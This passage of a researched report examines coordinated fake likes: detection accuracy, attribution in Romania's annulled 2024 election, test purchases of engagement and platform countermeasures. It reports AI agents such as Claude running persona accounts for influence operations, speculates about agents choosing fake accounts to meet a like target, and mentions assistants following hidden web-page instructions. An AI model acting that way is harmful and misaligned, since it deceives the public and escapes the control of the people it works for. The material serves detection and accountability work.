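Guo and colleagues removed this advantage in a stricter test by giving each invented account a twin that reviewed the same products at the same times, but in an unmanipulated copy of the data. Counting activity then did no better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of exactly 0.5, while their method scored 0.744. Distorted totals therefore contain information that activity alone doesn't. But when the invented accounts had to be found among about 1.68 million real ones, finding half of them required checking 5,144 accounts with their method, compared with 907 by counting.

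The method can also rate invented accounts as less suspicious than their innocent counterparts. This happened in a test on a narrower set of products, where changing three ratings per block instead of six gave a ROC-AUC of 0.182. The false five-star ratings had brought those blocks closer to the products' usual pattern.

It is unclear how well this would work for likes, which have only one value, unlike ratings of one to five stars. A platform would have to monitor something else, such as how likes normally build up during a post's first day. If the 200 accounts acted only once, the first row of the table suggests that the method could detect something odd about Maria's post but not identify the accounts responsible.

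Checking for accounts that repeatedly act together seems most useful alongside other methods. In a test where some invented accounts distorted ratings and others repeatedly acted in the same teams, a check for distorted totals scored 0.624, a check for repeated teamwork scored 0.750, and the two together scored 0.874.

### Most accounts are innocent

False alarms can outnumber correct flags when coordinated accounts are rare, as they can in bot detection. The table shows how four detectors would perform on a platform with a million accounts, 1% of which take part in coordinated engagement.

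| Coordinated accounts caught | Other accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 99 | 98% |
| 88% | 11% | 8,800 | 108,900 | 7% |

The last row shows roughly what the average results of Ariyarathne and colleagues would mean on such a platform. About 89% of flags were correct in their tests, where half of the accounts belonged to campaigns. If only 1% of accounts were coordinated, more than nine in ten of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

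The third row is often the better choice for a platform that intends to suspend accounts. It misses half of the campaign but wrongly flags few people. An investigator who only wants to estimate how many of a post's likes were coordinated might accept more errors, if the estimate allows for them.

An AUC of 0.75 is also less reassuring at this scale. It means that, on average, a quarter of the 990,000 innocent accounts, or nearly 250,000, rank as more suspicious than a given coordinated account.

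Human review can remove many wrong flags, but it takes time. At two minutes each, reviewing the 18,900 accounts in the first row would take 630 hours. Reviewing groups is quicker, and reviewers can often see patterns in a group that they would miss in a single account. For example, an account that follows a bakery, a gym and a dentist looks ordinary by itself, but 1,000 accounts that follow all three in the same order look coordinated. However, a wrong decision about a group affects everyone in it.

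### Fans, activists and newsrooms

Some wrongly flagged accounts belong to people who acted independently. Two hundred parents at one school might like the same posts about the bypass, the school and the football club because they live in the same place. Silva and colleagues' comparison with chance doesn't allow for this, because it leaves out topics and communities. It would be fairer to compare the parents with other parents in the town than with the average user.

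The choice of comparison accounts can change a study's conclusion. According to Iannucci and colleagues, earlier studies had suggested that influence operations run by different states were working together. Pantè and colleagues (2025) added ordinary accounts for comparison and found no statistical evidence of such cooperation.

Other flagged accounts really are coordinating but aren't deceiving anyone, such as those of fans and activists who organise openly. Ng gives several innocent examples from studies that typically looked for accounts performing the same action within five minutes. The Australian broadcaster 7News shared the same links through its regional accounts so that local audiences would see them. During the release of coronavirus vaccines, synchronised groups on X formed around mental health support, financial planning and care for the elderly.

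Ng also compared how tightly accounts clustered, on a scale where 1 means that any two accounts synchronised with a third are also synchronised with each other. In discussion of the film *Black Panther*, accounts that a classifier labelled human scored 0.998 and those it labelled bots scored 0.569. The accounts labelled human also clustered more tightly during protests in France. During the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, the accounts labelled bots clustered more tightly, scoring 0.785 compared with 0.245 for those labelled human. Tight clustering therefore doesn't show that an account is automated.

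Ng counts accounts as coordinated if they perform the same actions together more often than the network's average by over two standard deviations. Because this threshold moves with the average, a few enthusiasts will probably exceed it and be wrongly flagged, even in a network where nobody planned anything.

When a personal assistant likes posts for a user, the fair comparison is with other users of the same assistant. A platform can make this comparison only if it knows which likes came from an assistant.

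### What agents might change

AI agents are a bigger problem for detectors that compare wording, since a language model can phrase every post differently. But varied wording doesn't necessarily hide whom the accounts support. Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested detectors on a network of 1,140 automated accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, many of which promoted cryptocurrency scams. Comparing hashtags found 21% of the accounts, while comparing retweets found nearly all of them, with very few false alarms, because the accounts shared such similar material.

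ChatGPT supplied the content for that network, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that also decide what to share. The agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation made that decision themselves, and their re-shares still overlapped unusually often, though nobody was trying to detect them.

An agent that gives each account its own interests, as Claude did in the 2025 operation, could weaken the overlap between accounts. It probably can't eliminate the overlap while the accounts serve the same client, because enough of their likes still have to go to the posts the client wants to promote. According to the large-group result from Iannucci and colleagues, many weak coincidences can still reveal that a group exists, though the platform may struggle to identify its members.

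A detector can also be useful without catching every account. Cao and colleagues calculate that SynchroTrap limits how quickly an operator can act, even one with unlimited accounts. For the town, a campaign that can deliver only a few likes a day may matter much less than one that can deliver 200 in an hour.

Published accuracy figures may still overstate how well detectors work against AI agents that change their behaviour in response. In the 2026 study by Iannucci and colleagues, the crudest timing tests were best at identifying known operations, which means those operations had made little effort to behave like ordinary users. The researchers suggest that platforms may have missed operations that hid better, so the data would not include them. None of the detection experiments described here tests a detector against agents that adapt to it.

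### What outside researchers can see

To investigate the 200 likes, an outsider would first have to find out which accounts gave them. X made this much harder in June 2024, when it hid the lists of people who had liked a post from everyone except the post's author. Outsiders can still see the number of likes, but they can no longer link accounts to the posts they liked, which is the first step in the standard procedure.

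Maria could hand over her own list, but it would show only that the 214 accounts all liked the same post, which is equally true of the 14 real residents. To find out which accounts keep acting together, an investigator would need lists from many authors or records from X. Reposts are easier to study because X still shows who made them.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets qualifying researchers collect data that is already public on a very large platform, but this doesn't include hidden likes. For non-public data, they have to apply through a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base (Ireland for X) makes the final decision. Applicants have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure.

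Research on coordinated likes could well qualify, since the act requires platforms to consider manipulation through fake or automated use when they assess risks to society. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or reveal trade secrets, and platforms seem likely to object on those grounds to requests for records of how they catch fake accounts.

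Even complete lists of likes would not show which ones were coordinated, so researchers mostly test their methods on accounts that platforms have already linked to operations and on ordinary accounts chosen for comparison. The collection used by Iannucci and colleagues includes at most 100 posts from the relevant dates for each ordinary account, but much fuller data on the operations. A detector may be telling the two groups apart partly by how their data were collected.

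Silva and colleagues write that data on past and current operations is extremely difficult to get because most platforms are not transparent. Cao and colleagues could check SynchroTrap's results by asking Facebook's security specialists to inspect the accounts. An outside researcher with a list of likes but no internet addresses or login records usually has no comparable way to check.

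## Attributing coordinated engagement to an operator

Suppose a platform has good evidence that the 200 accounts that liked Maria's post acted together. People in the town will want to know who was behind them. A seller of likes may have run the accounts, a marketing firm may own the seller, and a builder with land beside the bypass may have paid the firm. Investigators have to establish each of these links separately.

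### From accounts to a client

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These accounts acted together | Overlapping likes and follows; the platform's log-in records | Who ran them |
| This service ran them | Shared servers or software; a test purchase that brings likes from the same accounts | Who owns the service |
| This organisation operates the service | Company and domain registrations; payment records; an AI provider's account records; staff who talk | Whose order it was filling |
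| This client paid | Invoices; bank records; messages placing the order | Whether the client knew how the seller would fill it |

A test purchase is probably the most practical of these for an outsider. When the NATO centre's researchers bought engagement in 2025, they recorded the 30,011 accounts that delivered it. If some of those accounts had liked Maria's post, that would be good evidence of where her likes came from, though sellers may resell one another's services.

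An AI provider can use its records to identify an organisation that has hidden itself well everywhere else. Anthropic linked three influence operations to Iranian state institutions even though the operators had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers. The operators repeatedly mentioned their employers and jobs in their conversations with Claude, and some of their documents had an institution's name in the footer. People can lie to a chatbot, so Anthropic also checked these details against public sources. In the Central African Republic case, Anthropic started with a tip from outside investigators, who independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

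Investigators should state their confidence in each claim separately, because doubts add up. Suppose they are 95% sure that the accounts acted together. If so, they are 80% sure which service ran them, then 70% sure who owns it and 50% sure who paid. The chance that the whole story is right is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 27%.

A headline naming the client would probably be wrong, even though the evidence of coordination was excellent. It would be better to report that the accounts almost certainly acted together, that a named service probably ran them, and that the client is unknown.

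### Why the person who benefits may not be the buyer

Maria gained from the likes, but so did the builder and anyone else who wanted the road. An opponent could have bought them to make her look dishonest. Almost anyone could have afforded them, since the NATO centre's ten test payments totalled about $230.

Something like this may have happened to Victor Ponta, a candidate in Romania's 2025 presidential election. According to EDMO (2025), a European network that studies disinformation, his TikTok videos had a few thousand views but nearly 90,000 likes. After his campaign complained, TikTok reportedly removed more than 16,000 fake accounts that followed him. The campaign called this an attack, as Nicușor Dan's campaign had done in a similar case. A campaign that had bought the likes would also have reason to call them an attack. But a buyer who hoped to impress voters would be unlikely to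 want many times more likes than views, though a careless seller might have delivered them anyway.

An operation's political slant is also weak evidence of who runs it. One man in Gaibandha District ran the fake-news operation in rural Bangladesh. Anthropic found that it consistently supported the Awami League, but found no proof that the party had directed or funded it.

Asking who benefits from coordinated engagement is a reasonable way to list possible operators. Choosing among them takes evidence that would be unlikely if one of the others were responsible, such as an invoice for the campaign.

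### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% a few weeks earlier, and he had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the authorities published declassified notes about his online campaign, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The court cited breaches of electoral law, particularly the rules on open campaign finance. It could rule on those grounds without identifying who ran any TikTok accounts.

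People often describe the case as one Russian campaign, but several kinds of activity promoted Georgescu on TikTok:

| Activity | Who was involved | What is unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Posting coordinated on Telegram | Organisers who told supporters what to post | How many of the accounts were fake |
| Videos about an ideal president | About 130 influencers, hired through the online marketplace FameUp | Who turned the campaign to Georgescu's advantage |
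| Gifts of money to accounts that promoted him | A Romanian citizen, Bogdan Peșchir | Where the money came from |
| Emails offering influencers €1,000 | FA Agency, supposedly a South African company | Its client |
| Comments from 27,217 fake accounts | A seller of fake engagement | Who directed it |

The most widely repeated figure, 25,000 accounts, comes from the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). According to the note, these accounts were tied to Georgescu's campaign and became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated from as far back as 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. The service saw no shared internet addresses among the accounts and took this as a sign of a deliberate method.

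This is weak evidence, because 25,000 real supporters would mostly have different addresses too, although a complete absence of sharing would be slightly odd, since people in the same household or on the same mobile network often share an address. Data that TikTok gave the authorities suggest a mixture of real and purpose-made accounts. Of 1,183 accounts that used a campaign hashtag in all their videos, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the others belonged to real people who posted voluntarily.

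A Telegram channel gave supporters of a Romanian presidential candidate ready-made material and instructions on which hashtags and emoji to use. In *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), the Atlantic Council's DFRLab considers coordination on Telegram central to the campaign's reach, but points out that such political coordination isn't inherently illegal. The channel was fairly small on election day, with 1,088 subscribers, and had 5,005 a week later.

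The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, declassified at the same time, is hard to reconcile with the intelligence service's account. The ministry had identified no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November. It placed the jump to hundreds of millions of views after 25 November, when the election result had already made Georgescu famous.

TikTok's findings changed several times. In November, TikTok (2024) said it had found nothing to support a claim about 5,000 fake accounts. On 6 December, in the first of a series of updates, TikTok (2024) reported removing 78 accounts that operated from Romania and promoted Georgescu. The next day it told the European Commission that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of the network of 25,000 accounts. Ten days later it reported a network of 4,453 accounts operating from Turkey, and by 7 January it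 had banned 22,764 more that it considered part of the same network.

The total of 27,217 accounts doesn't confirm the intelligence service's claim, even though it is close to 25,000. These accounts mainly promoted AUR, a nationalist party, and to a lesser extent Georgescu. They had about three followers each and posted comments instead of videos. TikTok concluded that somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments, but it did not know who had directed this or where that person was. It also did not say how many of the comments appeared before the vote.

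TikTok blocked nearly 45 million fake likes and more than 27 million fake follow requests in Romania between September and early December. These figures cover all kinds of accounts, so they don't show how many of the likes and follows were meant for Georgescu.

A rival party paid for the campaign, in which influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Other accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. The ministry found that most of the influencers had not known whom they were helping. It believed Russia was involved because a Russian campaign in Ukraine had used small influencers in much the same way, and it called the two campaigns "identical".

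Later that December, the Romanian news site Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party (PNL), which had its own candidate, had paid for the influencer campaign. As Euronews (2024) summarised the report, a company called Kensington Communication had chosen 130 influencers for the party, and their videos got 2.4 million views. The report relied on an unnamed source in Romania's tax authority.

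Kensington confirmed that it had run a campaign for PNL through FameUp but denied promoting Georgescu. According to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, Kensington says somebody else altered its instructions and changed its hashtag on FameUp. bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* gives the original hashtag as "balance and seriousness" and the replacement as "balance and verticality", which Georgescu's supporters later used. Kensington said it would file a criminal complaint.

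If this account is right, anyone who assumed that the beneficiary was the client would have named the wrong side. The ministry's comparison with Ukraine would also have been misleading, because a similar method doesn't imply the same client. But the payment doesn't show who changed the hashtag or posted the comments. FameUp also named two other organisations, Progresia and Fundament, as the users of its marketplace, and French investigators found no trace of either.

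Peșchir's payments have the clearest source. TikTok confirmed that he had given $381,000 in a month to users who promoted Georgescu. This is strong evidence of who paid, but the money went to people who made videos or broadcasts, which is different from buying likes. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported that prosecutors had charged Peșchir in 2025 with 265 counts of voter bribery. They also charged Georgescu with six offences, but none concerned the TikTok campaign.

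VIGINUM, the French government's service for detecting foreign digital interference, built on reporting by *Le Monde* to investigate FA Agency in *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025). *Le Monde* had described the agency as a front for the Polish branch of GMG, a gambling-marketing company. VIGINUM found that the agency's website shared a server and some unusual code with a second site, whose self-description nearly matched GMG's. It also found job advertisements and a Kyiv address that linked GMG to Zlodei, a Ukrainian marketing firm.

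Many unrelated businesses share a server or an office building, so a combination of links matters more than any one link. Even so, VIGINUM could not say who the client was, or what these firms had done beyond emailing influencers. Zlodei's head had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. That doesn't rule out a Russian client, but it shows that a company's nationality reveals little about its customers.

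VIGINUM based most of its account of TikTok on other people's work, including the declassified notes, so its repetition of the 25,000-account figure isn't independent confirmation. Its official definition of foreign interference also fits engagement signals poorly. According to Vie publique, a French government information site, the criteria include manifestly inaccurate or misleading content. If a foreign government bought 200 likes for Maria's accurate post, VIGINUM might have to argue that the likes themselves were misleading.

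The European Commission has been investigating TikTok since Romania's 2024 election was annulled. In *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), it said it suspected that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce risks to elections properly. Whether TikTok did so is a separate question from who ran the accounts. The Commission could find TikTok at fault without identifying a single operator, and it could clear TikTok even if a foreign state had run thousands of accounts. The investigation was still open in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

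Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the election authority had barred. Nicușor Dan won with just over 53% (EDMO, 2025).

In the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (February 2026), US Republicans quote TikTok's statement to the Commission about the 25,000 accounts. They argue that it undermines the case for Russian interference, and accuse the Commission of using its powers to silence conservatives. The statement is relevant, but TikTok made it before finding the network operating from Turkey. The committee also writes that another Romanian party had funded the alleged Russian campaign. This claim is too broad, because the reports about PNL concern the influencers, not the gifts, the Telegram channel or the fake commenters.

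There was little evidence of a Russian client when the court ruled. The intelligence service's first note does not name a state as the client. Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* reports that the declassified material raised the possibility of state direction. The House committee quotes an April 2025 BBC report that the authorities had still not provided concrete evidence of Russian interference.

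None of these investigations measured how much coordinated engagement increased exposure. DFRLab counted 1.4 billion views for the campaign's top dozen hashtags, but that total includes views that Georgescu would have had anyway. The advocacy group Global Witness found that TikTok's "For You" feed favoured him over his rival Elena Lasconi. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* points out that ordinary users' behaviour could have produced some of that difference.

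### Following servers and money

Shared infrastructure can link accounts or websites that look unrelated. In a case it calls GTG-54002, Anthropic linked about 70 fake local news sites to a single Claude account because the sites shared hosting and a deployment identifier, a code that marked them as parts of one installation. The domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

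Anthropic attributed the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Its evidence that one operator ran the sites is easier to check than its evidence that LKM was that operator, because Anthropic published the identifier but did not explain how it linked the Claude account to LKM.

Anthropic did not identify the network's clients. The network published 318 articles about Congo, which mostly supported the Congolese government, and many of its early followers were fake accounts with ties to the country. Anthropic thought a customer with a stake in the conflict might be behind this, but could not confirm one and found no evidence that any government directed the work. The sites also took opposing political positions in different countries, which is consistent with an agency working for several clients.

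Payments are not necessarily a surer way to find a client. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit trace the ten cryptocurrency payments that bought their test engagement. Although cryptocurrency transactions are publicly recorded, the unit could reliably trace only four of the payments to a seller. Tracing software identified two of the receiving addresses, and the analysts inferred the other two from how the sellers had used them. The remaining six payments went into wallets where payment companies mix many customers' money, and the public record doesn't show what happens inside those wallets.

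An investigator would have a harder job than the researchers, who already knew who the client was. All ten payments came from wallets that belonged to the exchanges Binance and Bybit and held many customers' funds. Someone examining a seller's incoming payments would therefore have seen an exchange's name at best, and would have needed that exchange's customer records to identify the NATO centre.

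One of the traced addresses belonged to a seller the researchers labelled RU1 and received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months. The label doesn't establish the seller's legal identity or location, although an expert consulted for the study thought the operator was based in Russia.

### Two accusations from 2026

In August 2026, X said that it had found a bot farm while investigating inauthentic Chinese accounts. According to *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments* (Moon, 2026), about 200 of the 200,000 bots (0.1%) focused on posts against AI data centres. X has log-in records that outsiders don't, so it may be well placed to tell where the accounts operate from and whether they act together. But a Chinese location would not show that the Chinese government ran them, and someone selling engagement from China could have a client anywhere. To check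 X's claim, outsiders would need the list of accounts and some of the data that X used to link them.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the US midterm elections. The passage quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) describes AI-generated videos of well-known actors and musicians attacking Democrats. It attributes the operation to Russia but gives no technical or financial evidence. It also doesn't show whether the same people made the videos and ran the bots, since a video's makers can buy views from someone else. A high view count doesn't show that many voters watched, either.

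Both accusations may well be right, but on this evidence X's claim is mainly about where the accounts came from, and the October report names an operator without giving readers a way to test that attribution.

### Did the operator order it, or did the agent choose it?

With an AI agent, knowing who ran the accounts and who paid may still not be enough. The same 200 likes could follow from very different instructions:

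| What the agent was told | What the agent decided |
|---|---|
| "Use these 200 accounts to like Maria's post" | Almost nothing |
| "Use these 200 accounts to build support for the bypass" | Which posts to like, and when |
| "Get Maria's post to 200 likes by Friday" | Whether to use fake accounts at all |

The Malaysian platform is close to the first situation, since a user chose the target and the number of artificial views. Anthropic's 2025 case resembles the second, because Claude pursued the client's goals by choosing which posts each account would like. In both, the operator clearly wanted artificial engagement. Evidence that agents given only a target might choose forbidden methods comes from tests, not from a documented campaign of fake likes.

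The most recent message to an agent may not be enough to establish who directed the engagement. Anthropic found that some operators kept their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In the Central African case, the operators had done most of the planning before they sent Claude anything. An investigator who saw only "carry on with today's posts" could easily conclude that the agent had chosen the targets, when the operator had listed them in a file.

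The investigator would therefore need the standing instructions and saved memory as well as the conversation. A list of the tools and accounts the operator supplied would also help, because someone who gives an agent control of 200 invented personas should expect it to use them. A record of each action, with its time and result, would show whether the agent reported what it had done and whether the operator let it continue. If Maria read on Tuesday that the likes came from fake accounts and told the agent to get more, it would no longer matter much whether she or the agent had the idea for the first batch.

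Where the records are complete, investigators could also rerun the task. Suppose the same model, with the same tools, gets fake likes in 4 of 100 runs when told to reach 200 likes, and in 90 of 100 when the instructions add "by any means". The added words would then be the more likely cause. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because the agent might have faced different posts or prices in the original run, and the model sometimes got fake likes even without those words. But it would be better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which may not accurately describe what led to its choice.

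Someone would also have to connect these records to the likes. An *agent identifier*, a code attached to each action that shows which agent took it and for whom, would let a platform ask the right AI company for the right session. Without one, investigators might have to match times, for example by finding that an agent sent 200 "like" commands in the same minutes that Maria's post received 200 likes. Activity from Meta's Muse is hard to trace because its browsing appears as the user's own. An identifier wouldn't reveal the agent's instructions, and an operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers could omit the identifier and delete the logs.

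Keeping such detailed logs puts other users' privacy at risk, because people tell assistants about their health, money and politics. A platform probably needs only the identifier, so the instructions could stay with the AI company unless an investigator had good grounds to request them.

An agent's freedom to choose doesn't excuse the operator. Whoever sets the goal, supplies the accounts and can stop the agent has the most control over what happens, and a client who demands an implausible number of likes without asking where they will come from deserves some of the blame. But if Maria made an ordinary request, had no reason to expect fake accounts and stopped the agent when she learned of them, more of the responsibility falls on the company that built or sold an agent that would use them.

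The same records could clear people. If the assistants of 200 residents had liked Maria's post, the logs might show 200 separate requests and no common instruction to promote the road. They might instead show that every assistant had read the same hidden instruction on a web page, or that a setting chosen by the assistants' maker favoured posts like hers.

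## Removing fake engagement and reducing its effect

A platform can act on 200 fake likes without knowing who ordered them. It can delete the accounts that posted them, remove the likes, or leave both in place and stop the likes from affecting the ranking. Outsiders can check whether accounts and likes have disappeared, but not whether a remaining like still affects the ranking. This makes it hard for them to compare platforms' defences.

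### Buying engagement as a test

The most direct way to test a platform's defences is to buy fake engagement for one's own harmless posts and record how much survives. Because the researchers place the orders themselves, they know which engagement is fake. The NATO centre in Riga has run such a test six times since 2019. In the 2025 round, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues set up 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. They then bought comments, likes, shares, views and followers from ten sellers, and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the orders. They measured the remaining engagement after four weeks and checked which accounts still existed after five.

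| Platform | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement remaining, 2024 | Engagement remaining, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| X | 82% | 61.9% | 43.4% |
| YouTube | 55% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| Bluesky | 55% | Not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Instagram | 22% | 98.6% | 84.0% |
| TikTok | 4% | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% |

The researchers report that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with about 13% in 2024. This is the average of the seven percentages in the table, not the share of the 30,011 accounts that were removed, which can be very different. For example, if one platform removed 90% of 1,000 accounts and another removed 10% of 9,000, the average would be 50%, but only 18% of all the accounts would have been removed.

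Platforms probably did improve, but it is unclear by how much. In their report on the 2024 round, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues gave that year's average as 15%, not 13%, after checking the accounts at four weeks instead of five. Adding Bluesky made little difference, since the 2025 average without it is 49.7%. The size of the test may explain more of the increase, because platforms had more activity to notice in 2025. The researchers bought about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views that year, four times as many as in 2024, when they thought platforms had probably missed the activity because there was so little of it.

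Deleting an account doesn't necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts, but 70% of the engagement remained, including some from deleted accounts. Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts, and none of the engagement disappeared. TikTok deleted hardly any of the accounts, yet at least 17% of the engagement disappeared. Across the seven platforms, an average of just over 70% of the engagement remained, compared with only half the accounts.

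The report gives conflicting figures for TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in a table. TikTok's result would be the third best at 68.13% but among the three worst at 83.13%. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as a weak performer, which fits the higher figure. Either figure would be an improvement on 2024.

The cost is also uncertain. The report gives €252 as the price of both the engagement on the 126 posts and a separate test with paid advertisements. It breaks the advertising cost down into €130 and €121, so the €252 is probably for that test. If it applies to the 126 posts, each comment, like, share or view cost about a quarter of a cent.

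In the advertising test, the researchers bought fake comments for their own advertisements. After three days, Instagram showed more than three times as many as they had ordered, X showed about a quarter of the order, YouTube showed about a fifth, and Facebook showed almost none. TikTok showed none, despite its poor record on deleting accounts. A single score for a platform would hide such differences between its products.

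### What the test leaves out

The researchers measured how much of the fake engagement remained after a month, but fake likes can affect who sees a post much sooner. If Maria's post gets most of its views in two days, removing the 200 likes in the fourth week will correct the count but barely change who saw the post. The speed of delivery may therefore be more informative. Sellers delivered 76.5% of the engagement within 72 hours in 2025, down from about 96% in 2024, and the researchers interpret slower delivery as a sign of better defences.

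Removal also raises the price of engagement that lasts. The price of a lasting like is roughly the price of a like divided by the share of likes that survive. On X, the share that survived four weeks fell from 61.9% to 43.4%, so a lasting like would have become 43% more expensive even if sellers had not changed their prices. An operator who needs likes for only one afternoon avoids most of this increase.

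Reporting fake accounts led to few removals. Five weeks after the purchases, the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. X removed only 2.5%, perhaps partly because its earlier success had presumably left only accounts its systems had missed. When the researchers showed TikTok some of the posts, the fake activity disappeared from those posts but stayed on the others.

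None of these results shows whether the surviving likes affected anyone's feed. X could leave every like visible but give it no weight in ranking, and that would still count as a failure in the test. To measure how much fake likes increase a post's exposure, researchers could run a randomised experiment, buying likes for only one post in each of many similar pairs. They would have to avoid buying views, which would distort the comparison. The posts would also need a real audience, since fake likes might help an established account but do nothing for a new one with no followers.

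### The platforms' own figures

TikTok publishes more about fake engagement than most platforms. In *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, Hutchinson (2026) reports the US figures for April to June 2026, which TikTok released that autumn. TikTok removed 14.6 million fake accounts and 781.4 million fake followers, and prevented 64.8 million spam accounts and 403.2 million fake follow requests. The removals were much higher than in the previous quarter, which Hutchinson notes could mean that spammers had become more active or that TikTok had become better at catching them.

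The number of fake accounts TikTok removes worldwide also varies widely by quarter. TikTok removed 76.9 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Himalayan Times, and 118 million in the third, according to ICT Frame's *TikTok Transparency Nepal Report Q3 2025* (2026). For the fourth quarter, Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) gives 147.7 million, while Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan for community guideline breaches* gives 143.8 million. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok took action on 86 million, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*.

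Most of the NATO centre's 2025 test took place in the fourth quarter, around when TikTok's worldwide removals were at their highest in this period, yet TikTok removed only 4% of the test accounts. A platform can delete a very large number of accounts and still miss nearly all of those that a particular group of sellers uses.

The figures don't include the fake accounts and likes that TikTok didn't catch. For videos, removals can at least be compared with uploads. TikTok removed 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos published worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, or about 0.4%, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Calculating the share of fake followers removed would require knowing how many there were in total. A platform could estimate the total by having specialists investigate a random sample of recent likes or follows.

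Even the direction of a trend in removals can be misleading. TikTok (2025) reported removing fewer fake followers but more fake likes in Europe in the first half of 2025. Sellers may have switched from selling followers to selling likes, or TikTok may have changed what it was looking for.

Other companies' figures are even harder to compare. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked in 2025, Meta reported removals of fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram, YouTube combined spam with misleading content and scams, and X's latest report covered 2024. Meta also switched from quarterly to twice-yearly reports in 2026, as it announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

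### Giving suspect likes less weight

Instead of deciding whether to delete an account, a platform can reduce the influence of its likes in proportion to its suspicion. On a page that ranks posts by votes, the weighted total could be

weighted likes = Σ (1 − p)

where p is the estimated probability that a like is part of coordinated engagement. Suppose a detector gives each of the 200 automated likes under Maria's post a p of 0.9 and each of the 14 residents' likes a p of 0.05. The total would be

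200 × 0.1 + 14 × 0.95 = 33.3

instead of 214. On a personalised feed, the platform could give suspect likes less weight when it trains the ranker, or leave them out of the training data.

This method does less harm to people the detector wrongly suspects, because they lose some influence instead of their accounts. It also gives the operator less information, since the likes stay visible and the platform doesn't reveal which ones count. The best evidence that it can work comes from *CoSimRec*, which tested a penalty for synchronised activity in simulated feeds.

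The result depends on the detector. If the operator's agents give each account convincing interests, and p falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the weighted total rises to 153. Reducing a like's weight also doesn't reduce social proof while the page still displays 214 likes. Keeping penalties secret hinders operators, but it also prevents innocent users from appealing, because they don't know they've been penalized.

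A platform can also check how much an outcome depends on suspicious activity. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X does this in Community Notes, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. The software can discard ratings that look coordinated, or recalculate a correction's score without them to see whether it changes much. A platform could use the same check to decide when a person should review a post. Maria's post would need review less urgently if it would be near the top of the town's page even without the 200 likes.

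### Trusting some accounts more than others

A platform can also give more weight to accounts with a good record. The reputation score in X's older code did this in part.

Community Notes shows why platforms need to be careful about how they define a good record. One of its filters removes a person's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match the final decisions about notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this filter by running X's published code on ratings from 10,750 simulated raters, including some "bad raters" who marked helpful notes as unhelpful.

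The filter worked well when fewer than about 10% of the raters were bad, but failed at around 12%, or some 1,300 accounts. By then, there were enough bad raters to influence the decisions that the filter used to judge them, so their ratings no longer looked unusual. The simulated system then published only unhelpful notes, even though the bad raters weren't coordinating. Any trust score that rewards agreement with the majority could have the same weakness, because enough untrustworthy accounts can become the majority.

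Other signs of trust can be bought. The European Commission fined X in 2025 partly because people could buy blue checkmarks without X meaningfully checking who they were. The long-dormant accounts in the Romanian case suggest that an account's age may not be much better evidence that it can be trusted.

The price of an account roughly indicates how well a platform's checks protect it. In the NATO centre's 2025 survey of the market, an account cost about 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 cents on X and 71.5 cents on VKontakte, so two hundred would have cost about €1.60, €2.60 and €143. Stricter checks raise the price, but they also exclude some real people. A resident who joins the platform to discuss the bypass has no record there, so a system that trusts only established accounts would give her very little say.

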